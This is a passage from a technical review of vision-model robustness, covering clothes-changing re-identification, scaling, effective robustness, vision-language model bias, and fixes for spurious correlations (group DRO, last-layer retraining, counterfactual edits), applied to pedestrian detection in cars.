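| also hide all outfits | 89.6% | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| adversarial loss | 100% | 55.2% | 40.1% |

The adversarial loss raised accuracy by 9.6 points on PRCC and 12.0 on LTCC without any new pictures. Training the network to recognise outfits (second row) lowered accuracy on PRCC by 12.5 points when clothes changed but by only 0.3 when they didn't, so a developer who tested only with unchanged clothes would hardly have noticed the drop.

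Some of the gain may not come from ignoring clothes. A general-purpose loss that pulls pictures of the same person together, without using outfit labels, reached 48.6% on PRCC. Gu and colleagues also removed heads and feet from the test pictures. The network trained only to identify people still scored 96.7% with unchanged clothes, so the cropping did little harm there. With changed clothes it fell to 18.7%, and the network trained with the adversarial loss fell to 24.5%, so both had relied heavily on heads and feet. Gu and colleagues noticed that most people in the training pictures kept the same shoes, so part of the "changed clothes" accuracy may come from clothing that hadn't changed. Hair can mislead a network in a similar way. *MSP-ReID* (2026) describes a method also designed to handle new hairstyles, which scored about ten points higher than the adversarial loss on PRCC.

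The figures in this table are much higher than Yang and colleagues' for the same dataset, so comparisons are safest within a single paper. For example, Gu and colleagues list PCB at 41.8% on PRCC with changed clothes, while Yang and colleagues measured 22.9%.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods do much better. DIFFER, which Liang and Rawat published in 2025, uses written descriptions to separate a person's clothes from their other features. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification*, also start from written descriptions of clothes. They work out which directions in the space of embeddings represent clothing, then train the network to produce embeddings at right angles to them. Nir and colleagues instead choose which pictures the network sees together, combining different people who look alike with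 pictures of the same person in very different outfits. The table gives rank-1 accuracy:

| Method | PRCC, same | PRCC, changed | LTCC, mixed | LTCC, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues (2022) | 100% | 55.2% | 74.2% | 40.1% |
| DIFFER (2025) | 99.9% | 68.5% | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| Kim and Kim (2026) | 100% | 74.4% | 85.4% | 56.1% |
| Nir and colleagues (2026) | 100% | 74.5% | 93.8% | 60.9% |

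On PRCC, the gap between accuracy with unchanged and changed clothes shrank from about 45 points in 2022 to about 25 in 2026, but accuracy with unchanged clothes was already 100% and couldn't rise. On LTCC, where both figures had room to improve, the gap was nearly the same in the first and last rows (34 and 33 points). In mAP, which is harder to saturate, Nir and colleagues' method still falls from 99.4% to 70.0% on PRCC when clothes change.

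Kim and Kim warn that DIFFER reported an unusually high baseline on LTCC, 54.6% compared with about 45% in other work using the same settings. They suspect a difference in implementation. The same doubt applies to the LTCC result from Nir and colleagues, who used DIFFER's code and started from its trained network.

Other recent results are lower. *QA-ReID* (2026) reports 64.1% on PRCC and 42.9% on LTCC with changed clothes. A general re-identification model in *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) has an mAP of 92.5% on Market-1501, where nobody changes clothes, and 46.2% on PRCC with changed clothes. Specialised models do not always perform better than standard ones. In *Learning to Balance* (2024), a standard model reached 44.9% on PRCC with changed clothes and beat most of the specialised models in the comparison.

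Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* that suppressing clothing information often lowers accuracy when people haven't changed clothes, and that an investigator searching for a suspect may not know whether the suspect has changed. Qian and colleagues point out that detecting the change first doesn't solve this, because the system would already have to know that the two pictures show the same person. Accuracy doesn't always fall, however. The sketch model was less accurate when people hadn't changed, but Gu and colleagues' loss function did not reduce accuracy on PRCC's same-clothes test.

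### Missing examples or misleading cues

In PRCC's training set, all 150 people appear in both of their outfits under the same label, so training penalised a network for treating the two outfits as two people. Gu and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained only to identify people, still scored 54 points lower when clothes changed, which means a complete lack of examples of changed clothes can't explain the drop.

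Training on a higher share of people who change clothes didn't help much. Qian and colleagues removed everyone who always wore the same outfit from LTCC's training set, which left 46 of 77 people. ResNet-50's accuracy with changed clothes went from 20.1% to 20.7%, and PCB's fell from 23.5% to 21.9%. But the training set was also smaller, which may have hidden a benefit.

Supporters of the coverage explanation can fairly reply that two outfits per person are very few. A network can memorise that two outfits belong to the same person without learning to ignore clothes, much as the Waterbirds network memorised its 56 exceptions. *Large-Scale Spatio-Temporal Person Re-identification* (2021) criticises PRCC and LTCC for their small size and for following a few recruited people in a limited area. For *CCUP* (2024), Zhao, Wu and colleagues generated nearly 1.2 million artificial pictures of 6,000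 people, with an average of 26.5 outfits per person. Two existing models improved when the researchers trained them on these pictures before training them on a real dataset, which supports the coverage explanation.

The strongest evidence for misleading cues comes from experiments that keep the pictures the same and change only how the network learns from them. Gu and colleagues' four training methods are one example. Nir and colleagues also raised accuracy on PRCC from 67.1% to 73.6% by selecting the pictures for each training step instead of choosing them at random. Most of the gain came from showing the network different people who look alike, probably because clothes are less help in telling such people apart. Choosing very different outfits for the same person added little on its own, as expected when each person has only two. Kim and Kim raised accuracy from 70.6% to 74.4% on PRCC and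 from 52.2% to 56.1% on LTCC by separating clothing from identity.

Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. On PRCC, ResNet-50 reached 45.6% with changed clothes when trained only to identify people. EVA-CLIP, a larger network that had already learned from pictures and their captions, reached 65.1% with similarly simple training, and Nir and colleagues' training method raised that to 74.5%. This rough comparison across papers suggests that the better starting network added about 20 points and the special training about 9, leaving a gap of about 25 points to the same-clothes result.

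Part of that remaining gap comes from the task itself, because an unchanged outfit is real evidence of identity and even an ideal system would make more errors without it. People find the task difficult too. Yang and colleagues describe a search in China in which 1,000 police officers spent two months watching nearly 300 terabytes of video to catch a serial killer who often changed his clothes. His distinctive body shape was one of the cues that helped them find him.

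### Identifying someone is harder than detecting someone

The size of these losses is a poor guide to how many pedestrians a car would miss. Re-identification has to tell people apart, and clothes are often the most visible difference between them. A detector has to recognise what people share, and its training examples include people in jeans, suits and raincoats, so it learns to label them all "person" despite their different outfits. It can still learn to rely on ordinary clothing in general, but swapping a blue jumper for a green one doesn't remove that cue.

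Re-identification datasets also leave out anyone the detector missed. Qian and colleagues used Mask R-CNN, a standard detector, to cut the people out of LTCC's video. The detector must have found people in all 478 outfits at least some of the time, including in pictures where ResNet-50 later confused them with someone else. But LTCC can't be used to measure how often the detector missed people because of their clothes, since those people would not be in the dataset. The video was also filmed inside an office building, where headlamps rarely shine on people wearing reflective strips.

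## Whether larger models and broader training close the gap

On PRCC, the dataset of people who changed clothes, replacing ResNet-50 with the larger EVA-CLIP seemed to add about 20 points of accuracy. If the vision systems in cars gained as much, their trouble detecting people in unusual clothing might fade as developers adopted larger models trained on more pictures. In Xiao and colleagues' background tests, more training pictures hardly narrowed the gap, but even their largest training set was tiny compared with those used for later models.

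### The case for scale

CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, provided the first strong evidence that scale helps. It classifies a new picture by choosing the label that fits it best. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On sketches of the same classes, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 scored 25.2%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%.

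The same year, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, compared people with a wide range of models on 17 sets of distorted or restyled pictures. The best models did better than people on most of the sets, but the models still got different pictures wrong than people did.

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported that their largest model had a shape bias of 87% on images where shape and texture conflict. ResNet-50 had scored 22% on the same test, and people 96%. The new model largely lacked the texture bias that had seemed a basic weakness of neural networks in 2018.

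Newer models have since overtaken it on some hard tests while being much smaller. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from pictures alone, without labels or captions. It also gives results for its predecessor DINOv2 and for two recent models trained on captioned pictures, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder:

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet pictures | Artistic renderings | ObjectNet |
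|---|---|---|---|
| 22-billion-parameter transformer (2023) | 89.5% | 94.3% | 74.3% |
| DINOv2 (2023) | 87.3% | 81.1% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | 89.3% | 92.2% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 88.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% |

The first row comes from a slightly different test procedure, so small differences from the other rows mean little. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are easier to compare. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points on ordinary pictures but by 12.6 points on ObjectNet.

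### Effective robustness

A model that does well on unusual pictures may simply be better at all pictures. Effective robustness accounts for this by taking a model's accuracy under a distribution shift and subtracting the accuracy predicted from its results on ordinary pictures.

In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the gap for detectors. They searched the internet for pictures of the 80 everyday classes in COCO, a standard detection dataset that includes people, cars and animals. The 6,782 pictures they kept show these objects in bad weather, or as paintings, handmade models, cartoons, tattoos or sketches. They scored detectors by average precision, averaged over classes and over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

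They fitted a line to 11 classic detectors and found that each extra point on ordinary photographs went with 0.45 extra points on the unusual pictures. Effective robustness is therefore

$$\text{ER} = \text{score}_{\text{unusual}} - 0.45 \times \text{score}_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

YOLOv7, a fast detector, and GLIP-L, a slow one also trained on captioned pictures, score almost the same on the usual benchmark of ordinary photographs (51.2 and 51.4). The line therefore predicts about 23 for both on the unusual ones. YOLOv7 scores 29.0 there, 6 points above the prediction, while GLIP-L scores 48.0, 25 points above it.

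| Detector | Ordinary | Unusual | Effective robustness | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 | 21.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 51.2 | 29.0 | +6.0 | 161 |
| ViTDet-H | 58.7 | 34.3 | +7.9 | 4.8 |
| GLIP-L | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.9 | 0.5 |
| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 | 0.8 |

Model size alone doesn't explain these results. ViTDet-H is a very large detector, but its developers trained it only on the standard datasets, and its gain was barely larger than YOLOv7's. GLIP-L and EVA both had much more training data.

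Mao and colleagues warn that such detectors may have done well because similar pictures were already in their training data. Cartoons are common on the web, so they are no longer much of a shift for a detector trained on web pictures. The result doesn't show that the detector would cope with something rare on the web.

The 2023 scores no longer represent the best detectors. A detector built on *DINOv3* reached 66.4 on the unusual pictures and 65.6 on ordinary ones, an effective robustness of 36.8. The two sets contain different scenes, so the near-equal scores don't prove that objects in cartoons are as easy to detect as objects in photographs. Still, not every detector loses more than half its score on unusual pictures, as Faster R-CNN did in Mao and colleagues' tests.

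Effective robustness can also make a worse detector look better. EfficientDet-D1 scores 22.0 on the unusual pictures and has an effective robustness of 3.9. A larger detector in the same comparison scores 25.5, but its effective robustness is only 2.2 because its score on ordinary pictures is much higher. The score on unusual pictures matters more for detecting a pedestrian in a strange outfit.

### Backgrounds that most photographs share

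More pictures help when they include the missing appearance, but they may help much less when a spurious correlation holds across the whole web. For example, most photographs of polar bears show snow. A collection a thousand times larger would have many more polar bears on grass, but their proportion, which is what matters here as in the pavement example, would stay roughly the same.

CLIP's results on Waterbirds fit this argument. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. The lower figure is still better than the 60.0% worst-group accuracy of the standard network Sagawa and colleagues had trained, but it is 18 points below CLIP's accuracy on water. A related model trained on 12 million pictures instead of 400 million was less sensitive to the background, so the amount of data wasn't the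 deciding factor.

The Waterbirds dataset uses cut-and-paste pictures, but CounterAnimal, which Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, uses real photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app where people share pictures of wildlife. It divides the photographs by whether the background is common or uncommon for the animal, such as snow or grass for polar bears.

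Wang and colleagues objected that earlier tests had been built around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, which made CLIP look good. Some of those tests consist of pictures that an ImageNet model had got wrong. On their own test, CounterAnimal, uncommon backgrounds hurt CLIP models more than models trained on ImageNet. But they had chosen the backgrounds by looking for large drops in a CLIP model's accuracy, so their test is biased against CLIP. They also found that larger models and better training data reduced the drops in accuracy.

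Later work confirmed the drop but questioned its cause. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model from the original study lost more than 5 points on the uncommon backgrounds. When the researchers used masks to separate the animal from its surroundings, two of the models still lost about 10 and 6 points, so the background can't have been the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. This is plausible, because someone who photographs an animal in an unusual place may be standing further away.

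CounterAnimal is therefore better evidence that CLIP struggles with unusual photographs than that backgrounds cause the errors. There is separate evidence that backgrounds matter, though. All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested, including CLIP, did worse on mismatched backgrounds.

Larger models seem to reduce this problem but not remove it. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether CLIP could tell pictures that show a member of a class from pictures that show only things that often appear with it. CLIP did better than simple classifiers trained on labelled pictures, and its larger versions consistently did better than its smaller ones.

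### Altered logos and five-legged animals

Many recent systems are vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. They have learned a lot about what things usually look like, and this can cause mistakes when a picture shows something different.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things. They gave dogs a fifth leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and removed pieces from chessboards. They then asked five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17%. About three-quarters of their answers about the altered pictures fitted the familiar version instead. Accuracy was 2% for animals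 with an extra leg.

The two newest models in the study were both from 2025. GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older models, at 31%, while Grok-4 did no better, at 18%. GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but animals' legs only 5% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores don't show how well the best systems perform in late 2026.

What the study shows about size is more interesting, because it compares small and large versions of the same open models:

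| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on altered pictures | Answers matching the usual fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 16.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 13.9% | 67.9% |
| Pixtral | 12 billion | 12.2% | 59.0% |
| Pixtral | 124 billion | 13.6% | 72.3% |

The larger versions gave the usual answer more often, and their accuracy hardly changed. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, reached 33% because its developers had trained it to point at the things it counts. It scored 74% on the animals.

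Vo and colleagues also looked for where the error arises. They trained a simple classifier on the output of one model's image encoder that could tell four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time. The complete model scored 50%, no better than chance, and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. The encoder had therefore detected the extra leg, but the language model overrode that information.

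A pedestrian detector without a language model can't fail in quite this way. An extra leg also isn't a superficial change, and a system that overlooked it could still find the dog. The result about backgrounds is easier to apply to pedestrian detectors. When the researchers removed the surroundings from the altered pictures, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Familiar surroundings can outweigh what is visible in the object itself, even in models trained on a very wide range of pictures.

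### Recoloured pictures

Size helps much more with colour. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models on 493 pictures, with questions whose answers don't depend on colour. Each picture also had nine recoloured versions, made by rotating the hues by three different amounts in each of three areas: the whole picture, the object the question was about, and the largest area irrelevant to the question. A model got credit for a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions.

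The scores ranged from 38.7% to 86.2%. In the InternVL2.5 family, they rose steadily with size, from 52.3% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 69.8% at 8 billion and 86.2% at 78 billion. GPT-4o scored only 46.2%, but this rose to 69.9% when the researchers had it reason step by step before answering.

These figures may make the models look more sensitive to colour than they are. Suppose a model answers each version correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get all ten versions right only 74% of the time, even if colour had no effect. The score also counts pictures that a model got wrong before any recolouring. Small models are worse at most questions, so part of the rise in score with model size must come from greater accuracy overall.

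The models in *ColorBench* date from early 2025 or before, so the trend across model sizes will stay relevant longer than any single score. This trend is consistent with the weak effect of colour in the daytime track tests. Like other tests that shift only the hue, *ColorBench* can't show how models would perform on a dark road.

### Fitting the gains into a car

GLIP-L, one of the most robust detectors in 2023, processed one image every two seconds. A car at 40 km/h would travel 22 m between images, compared with 7 cm using YOLOv7. These processing speeds come from research computers, and newer hardware is faster, but DINOv3 has about 900 times as many parameters as the detector in SMIRK, the simulated braking system.

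Developers can train a small model to reproduce the output of a large one and put the small model in the car. This method, called distillation, passes on some of what the large model learned, but perhaps not its advantage on unusual pictures.

*Track-On2* (2025) compared small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 as image encoders for software that follows points through a video. Both had the same 21-million-parameter design, but the small DINOv3, distilled from the large one, scored 0.6 and 0.2 points lower on the two test sets. The researchers suspect that it was too small to benefit. A version with 29 million parameters did better. The differences are tiny, and following points is a different task from finding people, but the results show that a big improvement in a large model needn't reach its smallest versions.

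Better design can improve a detector's performance on unusual images without slowing it much. When Mao and colleagues replaced the part of Faster R-CNN that extracts image features, its score on such images rose from 16.4 to 24.9. The same replacement slowed the closely related Mask R-CNN only from 16.1 to 15.8 images per second. Neither detector needed extra training data.

The best recent test of ordinary-sized detectors is less encouraging. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, took COCO photographs with a single labelled object and replaced the background with other natural scenes. They used a fixed threshold of 0.25 and counted how many more objects each detector missed:

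| Detector | Missed objects | False alarms | Average precision kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | 81% |
| D-FINE-L | +152% | −33% | 87% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | 93% |
| RF-DETR-L | +184% | −53% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | 89% |

YOLO26M, a recent YOLO model, kept 93% of its average precision, but its misses more than doubled. RF-DETR's misses nearly tripled, even though this fast detector starts from a small version of DINOv2, which was broadly pretrained.

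The percentages are relative, so it is hard to judge danger from them. A rise of 159% would take a miss rate of 4% to about 10%, but a miss rate of 20% to 52%. Relative figures also make good detectors look fragile, because a few extra misses are a large increase for a detector that missed few objects. The averages cover 30 classes, such as vehicles, animals and furniture, and aren't miss rates for pedestrians.

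Another finding that matters for cars is that most of the missed objects didn't have a box with a score just under the threshold. The detectors seem to have formed no usable box at all, so lowering the threshold would recover few of these objects. This is harder to fix than the earlier example, where a pedestrian's score drops from 0.62 to 0.45.

Zlotnikov and colleagues rated each background by how often the object appears in such scenes. Detection was best for backgrounds in the middle of the scale and worse for both the least and the most typical ones, which complicates the idea that odd backgrounds cause misses. They report the same pattern in unedited photographs, so it isn't just a side effect of pasting objects into new scenes.

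Some developers build driving systems on large pretrained models. In 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, which uses Google's Gemini to turn camera images into a driving plan. They acknowledged that it could process only a few frames, used neither lidar nor radar and needed a lot of computing power. WOD-E2E, a collection of rare driving scenes that Xu and colleagues published in 2025, is meant for testing such systems. It scores a system's planned path against paths that human raters prefer. This is a sensible way to judge driving, but a system could miss a person in an unusual costume and still score well if the person wasn't in its way. Neither work compares the same pedestrian in different clothes.

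In ADAC's 2026 tests, almost all the cars failed with reflective work clothes at night. These tests are the closest evidence on whether progress in large models has reached ordinary cars. Some of the makers may have used large pretrained models, but whatever they used hadn't solved the problem. Broad collections of web images might contain useful examples, since a camera flash makes reflective strips shine much as headlamps do, but nobody seems to have tested whether detectors trained on such collections handle the strips better.

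A large model that is too slow to run in a car could still help with this. Engineers could run it on recorded night drives and compare its detections with those of the car's detector. Where the large model found a person and the car's detector didn't, they could check the image to see what the person was wearing.

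## Whether targeted data and training methods carry over to unseen appearances

Comparing a large model with the car's detector on recorded drives would give engineers a list of outfits that the detector misses. They could then add images of those outfits or change how the detector learns. Someone will eventually wear an outfit that isn't on the list, so it matters whether a repair for one appearance also helps with others. The evidence suggests that it often helps with close variants, such as a new background after training on other backgrounds. It helps much less with a different kind of change, and sometimes makes the detector worse at handling it.

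### Distorted colours and restyled pictures

The easiest fixes alter images that developers already have. Colour jitter, which randomly distorts colours, is safe only when the label doesn't depend on colour, which is true of pedestrians but not of traffic lights. Similarly, restyling images as paintings is safe only when the label doesn't depend on texture.

The experiments on texture bias found that both methods make networks rely more on shape. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) compared networks trained with and without restyled pictures to see whether restyling also helps with changes it doesn't imitate. Adding restyled pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures with faults such as noise and blur from 39.8% to 45.7%, and on artistic renderings from 23.8% to 27.6%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell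 from 76.0% to 74.6%.

The gain on faulty pictures counts as transfer because a painted surface looks nothing like camera noise. But the gain is small, since the network still got more than half of those pictures wrong.

### Artificial people in random clothes

Simulation lets developers choose what the people in training images wear. *PeopleSansPeople* (2021) describes a generator, built with the Unity game engine, that fills scenes with digital people in varied poses and labels the images automatically. Adding these images to the training data improved the models in the paper's benchmarks.

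Newer datasets include far more clothes. The people recorded for *Human4K* (2026), a dataset for reconstructing bodies in three dimensions, all wore motion-capture suits, so its developers used an image generator to put everyday outfits, such as tracksuits and jumpers, on the people in half the data. *BarbieGait* (2026), a dataset for recognising people by their walk, has about 100 items in each category of clothing, enough for more than 200,000 combinations.

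The 200,000 outfits are less varied than their number suggests, because they combine the same set of garments. If none of the roughly 100 tops has reflective strips, no outfit has a top with them. Randomised clothing prepares a model for new mixtures of familiar parts, which covers most of what people wear, but not for parts absent from the training data.

The same limit applies to pictures generated from written descriptions. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) lists outfits for its artificial pedestrians, ranging from a hoodie and sweatpants to a winter coat and scarf. Someone could add "reflective work clothes" to such a list in seconds, but they would have to think of it first, and the generator would have to draw reflective strips that shine as they do in headlamps.

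### Changing one thing in a photograph

Artificial scenes differ from real ones in many ways. Counterfactual images avoid this by changing one property of a real photograph and leaving the rest alone. *LANCE* (2023) describes a way to make them automatically. A language model changes one detail in a description of the photograph, such as the weather, and an image editor edits the photograph to match. If a vision model's answer changes when only an irrelevant detail has changed, the developer has found a weakness.

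*LANCE* uses these images for testing, but developers can also train on them. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) examined what happens when the editing is incomplete or wrong. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, run the experiments and write the text, so it needs independent confirmation.

Alavi added a second misleading cue, a photo agency's watermark, to a version of Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds. Training on pictures with exactly swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. But when 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class and kept the old label, worst-group accuracy was 63.4%, slightly worse than without the edited pictures.

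Editing pedestrian images carries a similar risk. An editor asked to dress someone in a leafy cape might paint over the person with a bush, and a detector trained on that image would learn to mistake bushes for people. In Alavi's tests, current editors more often changed too little. They damaged the object in at most 0.3% of accepted edits, but only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the kind of background. With these edits, worst-group accuracy on the standard Waterbirds set rose from 74.1% to 80.0%, compared with about 94% for exact edits.

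### Giving rare images more weight

Reweighting requires no new images. Suppose a training set has 95 images of people in ordinary clothes and 5 of people in unusual ones. In ordinary training every image counts equally, so the unusual group gets 5% of the weight in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. If each group gets half the total weight instead, one unusual image counts as much as 19 ordinary ones.

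The table compares three invented models. A loss of 0.1 means a model gives the correct label a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%.

| Model | Loss on ordinary images | Loss on unusual images | Every image equal | Both groups equal | Worse group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.195 | 1.050 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.215 | 0.350 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.353 | 0.375 | 0.40 |

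Ordinary training prefers A, even though it is nearly always wrong about unusual clothes. Equal weight per group favours B. The last column favours C and corresponds to group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $g$ is a group, $n_g$ is the number of images in it, and $\ell$ is the loss on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. In practice, training keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest current loss.

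This can fail with large networks because they can memorise the training set. Once the loss on every image is close to zero, multiplying it by 19 changes almost nothing. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with the usual settings reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where models classify celebrity photographs by hair colour, it reached 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevents memorising, raised these figures to 84.6% and 86.7%. Average accuracy was still 96.6% and 93.5%.

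Group DRO also needs a group label for every training image. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that needs group labels only for a smaller validation set and weights each image separately. The method gave high weights to birds on mismatched backgrounds and fairly high weights to birds in front of a shoreline, where the background is ambiguous.

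A weighting scheme has no images to weight for an outfit missing from the training data, so it can improve detection of people in unseen clothes only indirectly, by making the detector depend more on the body.

### Retraining only the last layer

There is good evidence, at least for birds, that networks often learn the features of the subject itself even when they don't use them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy on normal test pictures was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%.

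Their repair follows from this. The last layer of a classifier adds up the features that earlier layers have computed, each with its own weight. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers, discarded the last one and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group. Their comparison also includes group DRO:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
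|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| New last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

Both methods lowered average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, by about two to five points. In Alavi's newer tests, worst-group accuracy was similar to the earlier results for the retrained last layer (92.2% and 89.9%) but lower for group DRO on Waterbirds (86.3%).

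Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a model's last layer on objects pasted onto random photographic backgrounds. Accuracy also improved on objects in front of paintings, which the retraining had not included, but it improved only slightly on artistic renderings, where the object itself looks different.

A new last layer can't use features that the earlier layers never computed. When Alavi trained a network from scratch on small pictures with several strong misleading cues, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) studied last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that the repaired models could still rely on spurious cues.

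It isn't clear which case a car's detector resembles. If its earlier layers pick up a body between reflective strips, a few hundred well-chosen images might repair it. The background tests on recent detectors give some reason to doubt this, since most of the missed objects had no usable box.

### How one repair can undo another

Streets have many misleading cues, but Waterbirds includes only one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training set, 95% of the vehicles have a matching background, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country vehicle. Only 0.25% of the pictures have neither a matching background nor a matching object.

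The researchers then gave each repair method the labels for one cue or for both. Subtracting the drops they report from each model's accuracy on the usual mix of pictures gives these accuracies:

| Training | Cue with labels | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| Group DRO | background | 92% | 69% | 40% |
| Group DRO | object | 64% | 95% | 41% |
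| Group DRO | both | 81% | 88% | 75% |
| New last layer | background | 88% | 84% | 39% |
| New last layer | object | 78% | 89% | 33% |

Using group DRO to reduce a model's reliance on the background made it 17 points worse when the object was unusual. Using it to reduce reliance on the object made the model 18 points worse when the background was unusual. Retraining the last layer did less harm but also helped less. CutMix, a common method that pastes a patch of one training picture into another, isn't aimed at any particular cue, but it tripled the drop on unusual backgrounds.

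Li and colleagues also report this effect on ImageNet, but the evidence there is weaker. They had found that many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark, so networks had learned to associate the two. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points for an ordinary network and by 36 points for one trained on restyled pictures. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the 6-point difference amounts to three pictures.

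The discovery of the watermark may matter more than the comparison, because developers can't collect images to counter a cue they don't know about. Researchers had studied ImageNet for over a decade before anyone described this cue, and adding a watermark to every test picture cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Why would a repair make another weakness worse? Alavi's theory gives a simple answer for classifiers that add up evidence. Each cue has a weight $s$, and the classifier is right when

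$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0.$$

A repair removes one accompanying cue from both sums. This helps in pictures where the cue was misleading, but in others it was helpful and may have been compensating for a different misleading cue.

The pavement example shows how this works. The outline of a body had a weight of 2.2 and the pavement a weight of 2.9. Suppose there is a third cue, plain clothes, which agrees with the label 80% of the time and so has a weight of $\ln 4$, or 1.4. These are the scores for four people with equally clear outlines, and the classifier finds everyone with a score above zero:

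| Person | No repair | Clothing cue removed | Pavement cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain clothes, on pavement | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| costume, on pavement | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| plain clothes, off pavement | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| costume, off pavement | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Removing the clothing cue raises the scores of both people in costume, but the classifier now misses the person in plain clothes off the pavement, whom it used to find. Even so, the lowest of the four scores rises, and in this theory a correct repair never lowers it. If only the pavement cue is removed, the classifier finds all four people, because the outline then outweighs the one misleading cue left. Developers therefore need to find enough of the strong shortcuts, but not every shortcut.

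Alavi tested the theory on networks that sorted small pictures of cats and dogs containing eight artificial cues, such as a coloured border. Repairing four of the cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell clearly in 11 of the 15 such combinations of misleading cues and rose in none.

Such a large loss is unlikely in a good pedestrian detector. The animals in those pictures were hard to recognise, and a network using them alone was right only about 73% of the time. The harm was much smaller with clear photographs of birds. Reducing reliance on the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on pictures with a misleading watermark, and reducing reliance on the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points on pictures with a misleading background. At night, though, when bodies are hard to make out, a detector's loss may be closer to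 that seen with the cats and dogs.

### A wheelchair moving backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, tells a well-known story about a fix that backfired. In *Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* (2017), she described a friend who pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, faster than most people walk, while looking over his shoulder.

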